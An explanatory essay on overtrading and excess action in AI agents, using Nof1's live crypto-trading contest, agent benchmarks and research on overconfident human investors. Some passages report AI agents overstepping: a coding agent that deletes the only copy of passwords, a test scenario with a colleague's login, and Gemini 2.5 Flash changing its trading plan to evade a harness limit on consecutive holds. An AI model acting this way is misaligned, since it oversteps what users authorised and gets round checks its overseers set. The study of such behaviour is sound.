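# Overtrading and excessive action in AI agents under noisy feedback

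## What it means for an agent to act too much

Overtrading means trading so often, or on such weak evidence, that the expected gains do not cover the costs. Economists have long studied it in individual investors. AI agents, systems in which a language model chooses actions and software carries them out, can make the same mistake, both in trading and in other tasks. For example, a coding agent can rewrite a file that needed no change, and a research agent can keep searching long after it has found the answer.

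Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* describes a simple agent of this kind. In October 2025 Nof1, a company that tests AI models in live markets, gave six language models $10,000 each to trade contracts on the prices of six cryptocurrencies. Every two or three minutes a program sent each model recent prices, indicators derived from them and the state of its account. The model answered with one of four signals: buy, sell short, hold, or close a position. Its only instructed goal was to make as much profit as it could.

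The *agent* here is the model together with the program that calls it. An *action* is anything the agent does through its tools, such as placing an order, editing a file or running a search. The *null action* is the option of changing nothing, and in a loop this fast it can make up nearly all of the decisions. On 19 October Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the six models, bought 0.62 bitcoin at about $108,000. Over the next 15 hours and 44 minutes the program presented the position to the model 443 times, and the model held every time. An automatic order then closed the trade when the price reached a target set at the start.

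Designers give the null action different forms. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes DX Terminal Pro, a 21-day market in which 3,505 agents traded their users' money and every call to the model had to end in exactly one of buy, sell or observe. In *PredictionMarketBench* (2026), the model can reply without an order. *To Trade or Not to Trade* (2025) defines a hold at time t as leaving the position P and the cash C unchanged, so P(t) = P(t−1) and C(t) = C(t−1), whereas a purchase changes both and deducts a transaction cost from the cash. Holding still carries risk when the agent has an open position. Claude's bitcoin position was worth more than six times its account, and it gained or lost value with every price move while the model held.

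The *reward* is the number used to score an agent's behaviour, which in trading is normally its profit. Part of any profit comes from chance rather than the quality of the action, and is called *reward noise*. By 27 October, two of the six models in Nof1's trading contest had more than doubled their money. *Zero alpha* (2025), a sceptical essay on the contest, compares them with a simulated trader that traded the same coins at random, with similar borrowing and frequency. The random trader matched the leading model in about 10% of runs. When the contest ended a week after 27 October, those two models had small gains and the other four had losses.

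The *action cost* is the cost of taking an action, regardless of its outcome. Trading fees are the clearest example, but it also includes computing, the time a person must spend reviewing the result, and the risk of irreversible harm. Each swap in DX Terminal Pro cost 2.3%, so a token had to rise by about 4.8% between purchase and sale before the agent gained anything. The action cost includes only costs that the null action would have avoided. Nof1's payments for model calls don't count, because it paid for each call whether or not the model traded.

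*Gross return* is the return before trading costs, and *net return* is the return after them. The gap between them depends largely on *turnover*, the value traded in a period divided by the value of the portfolio. Claude's purchase, worth about $67,000 in an account of $10,259, alone produced a turnover of 6.5. (Odean (1999), in *Do Investors Trade Too Much?*, instead uses half the sum of purchases and sales, which can halve the figure for the same trading.) If the exchange charged 0.05% per order, opening and closing the position would cost about $68, a small part of the $1,844 that the trade would earn at its target price. But a trade of the same size that gained only 0.1% would earn about $67 gross and nothing net. The same thing happened in Nof1's trial runs, where the agents took quick, tiny gains and the fees erased them.

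Small transaction costs add up when an agent trades often. *Toward Reliable Evaluation of LLM-Based Financial Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) estimates that a cost of 0.1 to 0.2% for each purchase and sale can reduce the annual return of an agent that trades daily by 25 to 50 percentage points. In *OpenPM* (2026), a test of AI portfolio managers, returns before and after costs were nearly equal when a model bought once and held, while two high-turnover models lost 1.7 to 2.5 percentage points to costs over 44 daily rebalancings. Published returns often omit these costs. Of the 80 trading systems at the core of *Agentic Trading*, a survey by Xia, You and colleagues (2026), only 47 report explicit transaction costs.

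The *harness* is everything around the model: the prompt, the tools, the schedule of calls, the memory and the checks on what the model proposes. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) gives both this broad sense and a narrower one, the layer that calls the model, handles its tool calls and decides when to stop. The broad sense is more useful for judging activity, because any part of the harness can change how often the agent acts while the model stays the same. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats a test of an agent as a test of the harness and model together. A claim that a model overtrades is therefore incomplete unless it names the harness.

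### How rewards become behaviour

Reinforcement learning uses rewards to shape a model's behaviour. The model attempts a task from start to finish, choosing each action after seeing the result of the last. Each attempt is called a *rollout*. It receives a score, often only at the end, as Liang, Feng and colleagues (2026) note in *SAPO*. The training program then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the choices from high-scoring rollouts more likely in similar situations. GRPO, a widely used method that Liang and colleagues credit to Shao and colleagues (2024), has the model attempt the same task several times and scores each attempt by how many standard deviations its reward is above or below the group's average.

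Such a method uses only the score, so it can't distinguish a score raised by luck from one raised by skill. Nof1's contest didn't train the models this way. They traded as their developers had released them, and their profit appeared only as a number in the next prompt. If they traded too much, the habit was either already present at release or caused by the harness.

### Excess action

An *excess action* is an action with a negative expected net benefit compared with doing nothing (the null action), given what the agent could know at the time. "Expected" means averaged over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Overtrading is excess action in a market.

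Suppose a trade costs $5 and either gains or loses $100. If the chance of a gain is 60%, the expected gain is $20, so the trade is worth making even though it will lose money 40% of the time. If the chances are even, the trade is excessive because the expected gain is zero, which doesn't cover the $5 cost. It will still make money half of the time, so a single profit or loss isn't enough to tell whether a trade was excessive. Odean applies the same standard to people: rational investors correctly assess their expected profits and don't trade when those profits are less than the costs. In the accounts Odean studied, selling one share to buy another cost about 5.9% on average, so the buyer needed grounds to expect the new share to beat the old one by nearly 6%.

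"Could know" refers to what the available evidence supported, not what the agent believed. An overconfident trader believes that each trade will be profitable, so if belief were the standard, none of those trades would count as excessive. The standard also covers anything an easy check would have revealed. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an AI travel agent to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure. Models cancel first, then discover that no suitable seat exists, leaving the user with neither booking. Checking availability first would have shown that the cancellation was not worth making.

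Whether an agent acts too much depends on how its actions benefit the person it acts for. A stockbroker who *churns* a client's account, trading it to earn commissions, may correctly judge what each trade is worth to himself, but the trades are still excessive for the client. Similarly, an AI agent rewarded for visible activity could take actions that earn it reward but are excessive for its user.

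### Wrong, forbidden and exploratory actions

Choosing the wrong action is a different fault from acting too much, although one trade can involve both. Suppose the evidence favours buying ether, but the agent buys dogecoin. If dogecoin was still likely to beat holding by more than the fee, the agent chose the wrong coin but did not trade too much. If dogecoin was likely to do worse than holding, the purchase was also excessive. In that case the distinction matters for the remedy, because making the agent less active would prevent the dogecoin purchase but would not lead it to buy ether.

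Odean's account of investors helps distinguish the two faults in a long trading record. Investors who only overestimate the precision of unbiased information can expect, at worst, to break even before trading costs, so their expected losses are no larger than those costs. Investors who buy shares that do systematically worse than the ones they sell, even before costs, must be misinterpreting the information. An agent whose net losses over many trades are much larger than its fees is therefore probably choosing trades badly, and trading less will slow its losses without correcting its choices.

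An agent can act too much by doing things the user has not authorised. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) formally defines an action as overeager if it lies outside what the user's prompt authorises, explicitly or by implication, and either changes something in the environment or reads from a place listed in advance as sensitive. Its leading example is a request to tidy a folder of five files. Two are rubbish, two belong to the project, and one looks old but holds the only copy of the passwords for a live system. An agent that deletes all five tidies the folder but also destroys the passwords. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) uses "overeagerness" in much the same sense, for surprising and sometimes reckless steps beyond what a reasonable user would expect. It distinguishes overeagerness from scheming because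 the agent is still pursuing the user's goal.

Deleting the passwords was both forbidden and excessive, since a slightly tidier folder cannot outweigh the loss. An action can also be excessive but permitted, such as a trade that the user has fully authorised but that may not earn back its fee. In one of Lim and Neo's test scenarios, the server rejects an agent's login while a colleague's valid login sits in a nearby file. Using the colleague's login would complete the task, perhaps with little downside, but the agent has no right to use it. If lack of permission were just another downside to weigh, a large enough benefit could justify a forbidden action, which is a good reason to judge permission and excess separately.

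Exploration is the hardest of the three to tell from excess, because the immediate return can be negative in both. A trader may place a small order at an expected loss to learn how far orders of that kind move the price. The order is worthwhile if the knowledge improves later decisions by more than the order loses. Odean cites a model by Grossman and Stiglitz (1980) that applies the same logic: rational traders buy information only when the gain from it offsets its price. In software, an agent can often learn without changing anything. Liu and colleagues sort the 541 tools in their test environments into those that look something up, those that verify a condition and those that change the state of the world. The first two kinds make up 365 of them. A look-up can still be excessive if it is slow or expensive and its answer could not change what the agent does next.

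For exploration to justify an action, the agent must also be able to keep what it learns. Nof1's models had no access to their own earlier decisions, beyond the open positions and account figures in each prompt. A model could have learned almost nothing for its next call from a losing trade made as an experiment, so exploration does little to justify trading in that harness. During reinforcement learning, a failed attempt can still improve the model through the training update, even though the same attempt in front of a customer would do harm with no benefit.

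### Failing to act

The opposite error is to choose the null action when the benefits of acting outweighed the drawbacks. It tends to leave fewer traces, since there is no fee in the account and no deleted file to complain about. Before DX Terminal Pro launched, Barton and colleagues saw agents notice market moves but decline to trade because the prompt put the 2.3% fee before the market context. They named this form of the error *fee paralysis*. In writing about when a model should search the web, Anthropic calls the two errors *overtriggering* and *undertriggering*.

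*Abstention* means declining to act, or asking first, when the action would be unjustified. It is a skill only if the agent can also tell when to go ahead. Liu and colleagues test for this by pairing each task that an agent should carry out with a near-identical one that it should not. An agent gets credit only if it handles both correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

### The comparison with overconfident investors

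In finance, a well-developed explanation for unprofitable trades is *overconfidence*, which means treating one's information or skill as more precise than it is. An overconfident investor mistakes a weak signal about a share for a strong one, overestimates the profit, and trades when the true expected profit is below the cost. Daniel and Hirshleifer's *Overconfident Investors, Predictable Returns, and Excessive Trading* describes overconfidence as having mistaken valuations and believing in them too strongly. The paper notes that overconfidence persists in markets even though returns are measurable and feedback is plentiful, which one might expect to correct it.

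An AI agent that runs up fees on worthless trades looks much the same from outside. That the cause is also the same is a hypothesis, and counting trades cannot confirm it. Confirming it would require evidence that the agent overrates its signals, for example that it trades more when it states high confidence, even though that confidence predicts nothing. Nof1 noticed that the models' stated confidence seemed unrelated to their results, which is suggestive but doesn't show that they traded more when they were more confident.

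People trade too much for other reasons as well. Odean mentions a model by Dow and Gorton in which fund managers trade to show their employers they are not "simply doing nothing". A harness can put an agent under similar pressure even when the feedback has no noise. *LiveMACE* (2026) prompts its trading agents for a list of several actions by default, whereas *From Knowing to Doing* (2026) expressly lists doing nothing as an option in its prompt. Outside markets, Anthropic warns that developers who test only whether an agent searches when it should may end up with one that searches for almost everything. In Liu and colleagues' environments, the tools always return the same output for the same input and state, yet agents still take steps they should have withheld.

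Nof1 accidentally produced a small, clear example when one version of its harness allowed no more than three holds in a row. Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning included a complaint that it could not hold a fourth time. The model then issued a change to its trading plan to get around the limit and went back to holding.

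## How much action is justified when feedback is noisy

An agent sees only a noisy measurement of an action's benefit, so judging whether the action is excessive requires a calculation. The simplest case is a single decision.

### A single decision

Suppose an agent is considering a trade. Across all trades of this kind, the true gain before costs averages zero and has a standard deviation of t, the *prior spread*. The agent sees a signal, which is the true gain plus a chance error with a standard deviation of s. If both follow a bell curve, the best estimate of the true gain is

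estimate = signal × t² / (t² + s²)

Signals vary partly because true gains differ (variance t²) and partly because of chance (variance s²). The agent should multiply each signal by t²/(t² + s²), the fraction of the variation that is real. Statisticians call this *shrinkage*. The agent should trade only if the shrunken estimate is larger than the cost, which means the raw signal must be larger than the cost divided by that fraction.

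Suppose t = 0.2%, s = 0.6% and a trade costs 0.1%. A signal this noisy could be the average profit on the last 11 trades of the same type, if luck moves each trade by about 2%. The weight on the signal is 0.04/(0.04 + 0.36) = 0.1, so a signal of 0.5% implies an expected gain of only 0.05%, half the cost. The signal has to exceed 1% to justify a trade.

An agent that takes signals at face value buys when the signal is above 0.1% and sells short when it is below -0.1%. Signals have a standard deviation of √0.40 ≈ 0.63%, so about 87% of them exceed that threshold. The trades earn about 0.050% per reading but cost 0.087%, for a net loss of about 0.04%. The correct rule trades on about 11% of readings and gains about 0.003% per reading after costs. With one reading on each of 250 trading days, the first agent loses about 9% of its stake in a year, while an agent using the correct rule gains about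 0.8%.

In this model, an overconfident agent uses a value of s that is too small. The face-value agent is the extreme case, since it assumes that s is zero. The table compares agents that receive identical signals, with a true noise of 0.6%, but assume different amounts of noise.

| Noise the agent assumes | Signal it requires | Readings it trades on | Average net result per reading |
|---|---|---|---|
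| 0 (face value) | 0.10% | 87% | −0.038% |
| 0.30% | 0.33% | 61% | −0.017% |
| 0.48% | 0.68% | 29% | about 0 |
| 0.60% (correct) | 1.00% | 11% | +0.003% |
| 0.90% | 2.13% | 0.08% | +0.0001% |

Underestimating the noise by a fifth wipes out the profit. Overestimating it by half also forfeits nearly all of the profit, but it doesn't produce a loss, because holding costs nothing here. That asymmetry disappears when doing nothing is expensive. The weight depends only on the ratio of s to t, so overestimating the real opportunity (too large a t) leads an agent to the same mistake as underestimating the noise. All the agents in the table make money before costs, which fits Odean's argument about unbiased information.

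The weight an agent should give its trading record rises with the number of trades. If luck moves each trade by 2%, the average of n trades has a noise of 2%/√n, and the weight is n/(n + 100). The weight is therefore about a tenth after 11 trades and one half after 100. An agent that revises its strategy after three or four losses is reacting to a record that should get a weight of 3 or 4%.

Assuming an average true gain of zero suits trades in a competitive market. In other work, the expected gain before any feedback, m, may be well above or below zero. The agent should then shrink the signal towards m, which gives an estimate of m + weight × (signal − m). When a user has asked a coding agent to repair a failing test, m is large, so even a weak signal justifies an edit. For an unrequested rewrite of working code, m is probably negative because the rewrite could introduce bugs, so a slight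 improvement on one noisy speed test shouldn't be enough to justify it.

The rule also depends on the bell curve assumption. If a signal is occasionally badly wrong, for instance because a price feed breaks, a very large reading may deserve less trust than a moderate one. The rule also covers only a single signal. An agent that picks the best-looking of many noisy options needs to shrink its estimates more, and the same problem arises in training.

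### Correcting the same process again and again

Many agents make small repeated adjustments to something already running, such as a price, a schedule or a prompt. W. Edwards Deming, an American statistician who worked on industrial quality, devised a demonstration of how this goes wrong. As the Deming Institute describes it, an experimenter drops marbles through a funnel toward a target marked on paper and tries various ways of moving the funnel to bring later marbles closer. Deming used the term *tampering* for making adjustments without studying what causes the variation. The institute's management examples include changing company policy after the latest employee survey and resetting a quota to match current output.

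Suppose the funnel starts directly over the target and each marble misses by a random error with variance s². If nobody moves the funnel, the variance of the misses stays at s². If the experimenter instead moves the funnel after each drop by the full miss in the opposite direction, a marble that lands 2 cm to the right sends the funnel 2 cm to the left. But that miss was due to chance, so the next marble has its own error plus a 2 cm offset. Each miss is now the difference between two independent errors, so its variance is 2s² and the typical miss is 41% larger than if the experimenter had done nothing.

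Correcting only a fraction k of each miss does less harm. Call the funnel's offset from the target p and the marble's error e. The next offset is (1 − k)p − ke. In the long run the variance of the offset settles at ks²/(2 − k), and adding the marble's own variance s² gives

variance of the misses = 2s² / (2 − k)

With k = 1 this is 2s², as before. With k = 0.5 it is 1.33s², and with k = 0.2 it is 1.11s². No positive k improves on leaving the funnel alone. Over-adjustment also gives successive misses a correlation of −k/2, so a fully corrected process tends to miss on alternate sides.

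Some rules are worse than full correction. In *Tampering with a System vs. System Improvement*, Reshef lists one that measures each correction from the original target instead of the funnel's last position, and this makes the system "explode". Under another, the experimenter places the funnel over the spot where the last marble landed, and the marbles wander further and further from the target. An agent that keeps revising its latest summary without returning to the source document has much the same problem, because the errors in each summary carry over into the next.

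All of this assumes a stable process. Macgregor (1990), in *A Different View of the Funnel Experiment*, objects that stable processes are uncommon in continuous process industries, where active control has worked very well for decades. A chemical plant's raw materials and temperatures drift, and a controller that ignored deviations from the target would let the product drift too.

If the point below the funnel also drifts between drops, by a random step with standard deviation d, the best fraction k satisfies k²/(1 − k) = d²/s². This fraction is zero when there is no drift and approaches one as drift becomes much larger than the noise. The variances below are multiples of s².

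| Drift per step, relative to noise (d/s) | Best fraction to correct | Variance with best fraction | Variance with full correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 1.11 | 2.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.39 | 1.64 | 2.25 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 2.62 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 5.83 | 6.00 |

If there is any drift, never correcting eventually becomes the worst policy because the misses grow without limit. Full correction is nearly right only when the typical drift between observations is larger than the noise.

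The best fractions in the table take only misses into account, so they are too high if each adjustment also has a downside. Luceno and Box (1994), in *Discrete Proportional-Integral Control with Constrained Adjustment*, point out that controllers designed to minimise squared error can require excessive adjustment, and that much smaller adjustments are possible if somewhat larger errors are acceptable. For example, in the drift model with d/s at 0.5, correcting 20% of each miss instead of 39% raises the variance of the misses by about 10% but cuts the variance of the adjustments by about 71%.

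### Holding a position when trading costs money

Suppose an investor wants to keep 60% of a portfolio in shares and the rest in cash. Every change in share prices shifts the proportion, and without trading costs the investor would correct it continuously. With costs, the best policy is not to trade while the proportion stays within a *no-trade band* around the target. *Capital Market Equilibrium with Transaction Costs* (Constantinides, 1986) is an early analysis of such costs. Davis and Norman (1990), in *Portfolio Selection with Transaction Costs*, solved the problem for a fee proportional to the amount traded. They showed that the investor should trade only at the edges of the band, and just enough to stay inside it.

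Muhle-Karbe, Reppen and Soner (2016), in *A Primer on Portfolio Choice with Small Transaction Costs*, explain the width of the band by weighing two losses. In a band of width Δ, the portfolio strays from its target by an amount that grows with Δ. Near the best position, small errors hardly matter, so the loss from straying grows with the square, Δ². A narrower band makes the price hit the edges more often, and the amount of trading grows as 1/Δ. If the fee is c, the total loss has the form

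AΔ² + Bc/Δ

where A and B are constants. Setting the derivative to zero gives Δ³ = Bc/2A, so the best width is proportional to the cube root of the fee. The same expression shows why exact tracking is hopeless: as Δ approaches zero, trading costs grow without limit, however small the fee.

For an investor whose ideal proportion π is constant, they give the distance from the target to either edge as

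(3c/2γ × π²(1 − π)²)^(1/3)

where γ measures aversion to risk. With γ = 3, a target of 60% and a fee of 1%, the distance is 6.6 percentage points, so the investor should leave the portfolio alone while shares make up between 53.4% and 66.6% of it. At 68%, the right trade brings the proportion back to 66.6%, not to 60%. If the fee falls to 0.1%, the distance falls only to 3.1 points. A fee ten times smaller roughly halves the band, so even a very cheap market justifies a good deal of inaction.

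This kind of inaction costs surprisingly little. With a 1% fee and shares that have a volatility of 20% a year, the combined loss from fees and straying from the target is equivalent to losing about 0.03 percentage points of return a year. *Portfolio Choice with Transaction Costs* (2012) credits Constantinides with observing that a wide band has little effect on the investor's welfare. *Portfolio Optimization under Transaction Costs with Recursive Preferences* (2024) derives the cube root for a broader class of preferences, so the result is also fairly robust to assumptions about the investor.

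The size of a justified trade depends on how the cost is structured. Muhle-Karbe and colleagues contrast the proportional fee with a fixed charge per trade. Under a fixed charge, the investor still waits until the portfolio reaches the edge of a band, but then trades all the way back to the target, because a large trade costs no more than a small one. Human review of an agent's work often resembles a fixed charge. If a reviewer needs 20 minutes for any change, however small, the agent should save up minor edits and submit them together.

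A third cost structure leads to continuous trading. Large orders move the price against the trader, so doubling an order can more than double its cost. *Dynamic Trading with Predictable Returns and Transaction Costs* (Gârleanu and Heje Pedersen, 2013) assumes a cost proportional to the square of the trade's size. The best policy is then *partial adjustment*, in which the investor closes a fixed fraction of the gap between the current portfolio and an "aim" portfolio in every period. This fraction falls with higher costs and rises with greater risk aversion.

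The target portfolio gives more weight to lasting signals than the portfolio that would be best if trading were free. A signal that fades in two days will have lost much of its value by the time a slow trader has built a position on it. In a test on 15 commodity futures from 1996 to 2009, the policy used three signals with half-lives of 2.4, 206 and 700 days. With the study's estimates of trading costs and risk aversion, the investor closes about 4% of the gap between the current and target portfolios each day. The shortest-lived signal gets about 15% of the weight it would have if trading were free, while the two slower signals keep 93% and 98% of theirs.

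They compared policies by the *Sharpe ratio*, the average return above the risk-free rate divided by its volatility. A trader who ignored costs had a ratio of 0.83 before costs and −9.84 after them. The partial-adjustment policy had 0.62 before costs and 0.58 after. They also tried simpler rules that moved a fixed percentage of the way towards the cost-free portfolio each day, without favouring the lasting signals. Moving 10% gave −0.41 after costs. Moving 2 or 3% gave 0.46, the best of these rules, and moving 1% gave only 0.33, because the trader was too slow to earn much from the signals. They tested the policies on the same data they used to estimate the signals' predictive power, so all the returns are inflated. The comparison between policies is more informative. It shows that an agent can improve its net results more by choosing which signals to trade on than by slowing down uniformly.

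### When the effect of the action is uncertain

The calculations so far assume that the agent knows what effect its action will have, but not whether the action is needed. Brainard (1967), in *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy*, studied a policymaker who is unsure of the effect itself. He found that such a policymaker should do less than one who is certain of the effect, a result now known as *Brainard's principle*.

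Suppose an agent manages a shop's prices and wants to sell exactly 100 surplus items this week. Unsold items go to waste, and orders beyond the stock disappoint customers. Each dollar off the price sells 10 more items on average, but the true figure is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 5. A $10 cut hits the target on average, but its expected squared miss is (5 × 10)² = 2,500. An $8 cut falls short by 20 items on average, but its expected squared miss is 20² + (5 × 8)² = 2,000, the lowest of any cut. In general, if the effect per unit of action has mean b and variance v, the expected squared miss is smallest when the agent takes the action that would hit the target on average and multiplies it by b²/(b² + v), which here is 100/125 = 0.8.

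This fraction corrects for uncertainty about the lever's effect, while the shrinkage weight corrects for noise in the reading. *A Pitfall of Cautiousness in Monetary Policy* (Dupraz, Guilloux-Nefussi and Penalver, 2019) notes that uncertainty about the state of the economy alone doesn't call for a weaker response. The policymaker should act on the best estimate as if it were certain. But that estimate already includes shrinkage, so an agent with a noisy reading and an uncertain lever needs both discounts. If the shrinkage weight is 0.5 and the fraction for the lever is 0.8, the agent should make 40% of the adjustment implied by the raw reading.

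Central bankers took up the principle in the 1990s, largely through the economist Alan Blinder, who had served at the US Federal Reserve. *The Implications of Uncertainty for Monetary Policy* (1999) reports that Blinder thought it "extremely wise" but admitted that it isn't robust. Brainard himself noticed that the principle can fail when the size of the shock is correlated with the strength of the lever. If price cuts work best in the weeks with the most surplus stock, a larger cut can reduce the uncertainty.

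The principle can also fail when a problem may persist. The Bank of England's *Monetary policy and uncertainty* (1999) describes work by Thomas Sargent, who looked for the policy with the least bad worst case when nobody knows how persistent shocks will be. That policy can be more aggressive than the one chosen under certainty. The Banque de France cites Söderström (2002) for a similar conclusion about inflation of uncertain persistence. This may be the better model for an agent watching a server whose error rate has started to climb, since the fault could spread while the agent takes cautious half-measures.

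Dupraz and colleagues add a failure that depends on other people's expectations. If firms foresee a fall in inflation and know that a cautious central bank will respond to only part of it, they expect lower inflation and set lower prices, which makes the fall worse and forces the bank to respond further. In their simplest model, the bank ends up changing interest rates by exactly as much as a bank that isn't cautious, but inflation still misses the target. If the bank plans to correct 80% of the shock, the miss is 25% of the shock instead of the intended 20%. This loop requires other parties who anticipate the agent's restraint and act on it. A small trader in a large market is unlikely to face it, but an agent that negotiates repeatedly with the same suppliers might.

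In Brainard's model, doing nothing is also the option with the best-understood effects. This assumption fits a folder of working code better than a failing server. The model covers only a single decision, so the policymaker gains nothing from learning how strongly the policy affects the outcome.

### When more action is right

Each of these calculations can justify frequent action. If the cost of a trade in the first example falls from 0.1% to 0.01% and nothing else changes, a signal needs to exceed only 0.1%, so the correct rule trades on 87% of readings and gains about 0.04% per reading. The face-value agent made the same trades at the original cost and lost about 0.04% per reading. An observer who counted trades without knowing the cost could not tell which agent was overtrading.

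Many of an AI agent's actions carry little risk, such as running a test, editing a draft that nobody has seen, or making a change that version control can undo. But an edit that takes seconds to make and reverse is low-risk only if someone will notice that it needs reversing.

Changing conditions are another reason to act. If the real differences between trades double, so that t rises from 0.2% to 0.4%, the weight triples to 0.31 and the correct rule trades on 65% of readings instead of 11%. An agent with a threshold suited to a quiet market would miss most of the trades it should make. But faster change doesn't always justify more trading. *The General Structure of Optimal Investment and Consumption with Small Transaction Costs* (2013) finds that investors need to track their target closely when prices move rapidly, but should allow a wider band around it when the target itself fluctuates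 wildly, because chasing it would waste money on fees.

Finally, an action can be worthwhile for what it reveals. The *value of information* is the expected result of the best decision with the information, minus the expected result of the best decision without it. In the trading example, a record of 11 past trades allows a gain of 0.003% of the stake per decision. A record of 100 trades would raise the weight to 0.5, lower the required signal to 0.2% and raise the gain to 0.040%, so the longer record is worth about 0.037% on every later decision. Perfect knowledge would raise the gain to 0.079%, so research into a trade can add at most 0.076% per decision.

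Those figures can justify trades that lose money on average. Suppose an agent makes the missing 89 trades at a hundredth of its normal size. The fees come to about 0.09% of one normal stake. Better decisions earn that back by the third full-sized trade, provided that small trades teach the agent as much as large ones and it keeps a record of them. If the agent will make only one more full-sized trade, the small trades aren't worth their fees.

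The gain can be much larger when a cheap look-up precedes an irreversible step. Suppose deleting an old file saves $1 if the file is rubbish but costs $500 if it is the only copy of something important, and there is a 5% chance that it is. Deleting it blind loses about $24 on average, so the agent should leave it alone. If the agent first opens the file, at a cost of 10 cents, it can delete it in the 95% of cases where that is safe, for an expected gain of 85 cents.

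## What the records of human investors show

Brokerage records show how far real investors depart from these calculations. They list every purchase, sale and fee, and researchers can add how each share performed afterwards. But the records don't include investors' reasons for trading, so economists still disagree about whether heavy trading is a mistake.

### What trading does to returns

Odean studied customers of a discount broker, which carries out orders without giving advice, so no salesperson was urging them to trade. He examined about 50,000 purchases and 47,500 sales in 10,000 accounts between 1987 and 1993. In the year after a trade, the shares that customers bought gained 5.7% on average, while the shares they sold gained 9.0%. Switching therefore left them 3.3 percentage points worse off before costs and roughly 9 points worse off after the 5.9% cost of a switch.

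To rule out chance, Odean 1,000 times replaced each share with a random one of similar size and valuation, keeping the trading dates the same. A shortfall as large as the real one almost never appeared. But people also sell because they need cash, want to reduce tax or risk, or have too much money in one share. Odean therefore isolated cases in which a customer sold a whole holding at a profit and, within three weeks, bought shares in a company of similar or smaller size. Few of these customers can have had any aim except a higher return, yet the shortfall of the shares they bought against the shares they sold grew to 5.8 points.

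The shares that the most active tenth of customers bought returned 2.7 percentage points less over a year than the shares they sold, compared with a gap of 4.3 points for everyone else. The most active customers may have been slightly better at picking shares, although Odean notes that short holding periods also make the two returns look more alike. Their disadvantage was that they paid trading costs far more often.

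In *Trading Is Hazardous to Your Wealth*, Barber and Odean (2000) measured the effect on whole portfolios by following 66,465 households at a large discount broker from 1991 to 1996. The market returned 17.9% a year, the average household earned 16.4%, and the households that traded most earned 11.4%. When they sorted households into five groups by turnover, the busiest group replaced more than 20% of its shares every month, while the quietest replaced about 0.2%. As Daniel and Hirshleifer point out, returns before costs varied little across the groups. After costs, only the quietest group did better than a fund that tracked the S&P 500.

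Trading costs are large enough to explain the difference. The group that traded least earned 18.5% after costs, 7.1 points more than the group that traded most. The latter sold and replaced its whole portfolio about 2.6 times a year, so the difference amounts to about 2.8% per replacement. *Rationalizing Trading Frequency and Returns* (Bonaparte, Cooper and Sha, 2019) estimated the broker's commissions from the same records and found that most of the commission was a fixed charge of about $60 per order. If the gap between buying and selling prices added another 1%, it cost about 2.2% to buy and later sell $12,500 of shares, the average trade size, and about 7% to do the same with $2,000 of shares.

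None of this shows that the busiest households were overconfident. Barber and Odean (2001), in *Boys will be Boys*, tested for overconfidence by comparing men with women, because psychologists had found that men are more overconfident in areas such as finance. Among more than 35,000 households, men traded 45% more than women. Trading cut men's net returns by 2.65 percentage points a year and women's by 1.72. These differences are consistent with overconfidence, but gender is a poor proxy for it. Men also gamble and drive dangerously more often, so a taste for risk and excitement could produce the same differences.

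### Traders who keep losing

Many investors keep overtrading after they lose money. Day traders, who buy and sell the same share on the same day, are a good test of this because few people trade that way to raise cash or balance a portfolio. *Learning, Fast or Slow* (Barber, Lee and colleagues, 2020) found that in Taiwan, traders with a history of losses accounted for 74% of day-trading volume, and 97% of day traders were likely to lose money in future.

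*Learning Fast or Slow* (Barber, Lee and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the study that covers every trade on the exchange from 1992 to 2006, reports that more than three quarters of day traders quit within two years and that poor performers were more likely to quit. But among people who had day-traded on at least 50 days, 95.3% of those with past losses day-traded again in the next 12 months, compared with 96.4% of those with past profits. A single day trade in those 12 months was enough to count, so the 74% share of volume is stronger evidence of persistence, because it shows how heavily the losers traded.

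### How feedback can make overconfidence grow

One explanation for this persistence is *self-attribution bias*, the tendency to credit successes to one's own skill and blame failures on bad luck. Gervais and Odean (2001), in *Learning to be Overconfident*, modeled a trader who infers his ability from his results but takes too much credit for his successes. As he becomes overconfident, he gives his next signal too much weight and makes trades whose expected gain is too small to cover the cost of trading. Some of those trades succeed, even if only by luck, and he takes too much credit for them as well.

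A small example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose half of all traders are skilled and pick the right share 70% of the time, while the others are right 50% of the time. A right pick is 1.4 times as likely to come from a skilled trader (0.7/0.5), so it should multiply a trader's odds of being skilled by 1.4, and a wrong pick should multiply them by 0.6 (0.3/0.5). A biased trader counts each success as more than one. The table shows the probability that an unskilled trader who is right exactly half the time would assign to being skilled.

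| Trades so far | Correct belief | Each success counts as 1.25 | Each success counts as 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 29% | 39% | 69% |
| 20 | 15% | 29% | 83% |
| 40 | 3% | 14% | 96% |
| 80 | 0.1% | 3% | 99.8% |

With the milder bias, the trader's belief is 14 points too high after 20 trades, but only about 3 points too high after 80. In Gervais and Odean's model, too, overconfidence on average rises early in a career and then falls with experience. With the stronger bias, experience makes the error worse, and the trader becomes almost certain of a skill he doesn't have. In this example, experience starts to worsen the error when each success counts as about 1.5 successes. Above that, even a record with as many failures as successes raises the trader's opinion of himself.

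Investors tend to trade more after doing well. Daniel and Hirshleifer describe research on early users of online trading, who tended to switch to it after unusually good results and then traded more actively. Barber and colleagues cite research on Indian investors, who also traded more after recent profits. Whether they had made a profit affected their trading more than the size of the profit did. This pattern is consistent with people counting wins, but it doesn't prove bias on its own, because a trader who learned correctly would also trade more after a success.

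*Disposed to Be Overconfident* (Gödker, Odean and Smeets, 2026) describes how investors can become overconfident without taking too much credit for their successes. Investors tend to sell shares that have risen and keep those that have fallen, a pattern known as the *disposition effect*. If they judge their skill by the trades they have closed, they leave out many of their failures. Suppose an investor puts the same amount into ten shares, of which five rise by 10% and five fall by 10%. She sells four of the winners and one of the losers. Her investments have made nothing overall, but four of her five closed trades made money.

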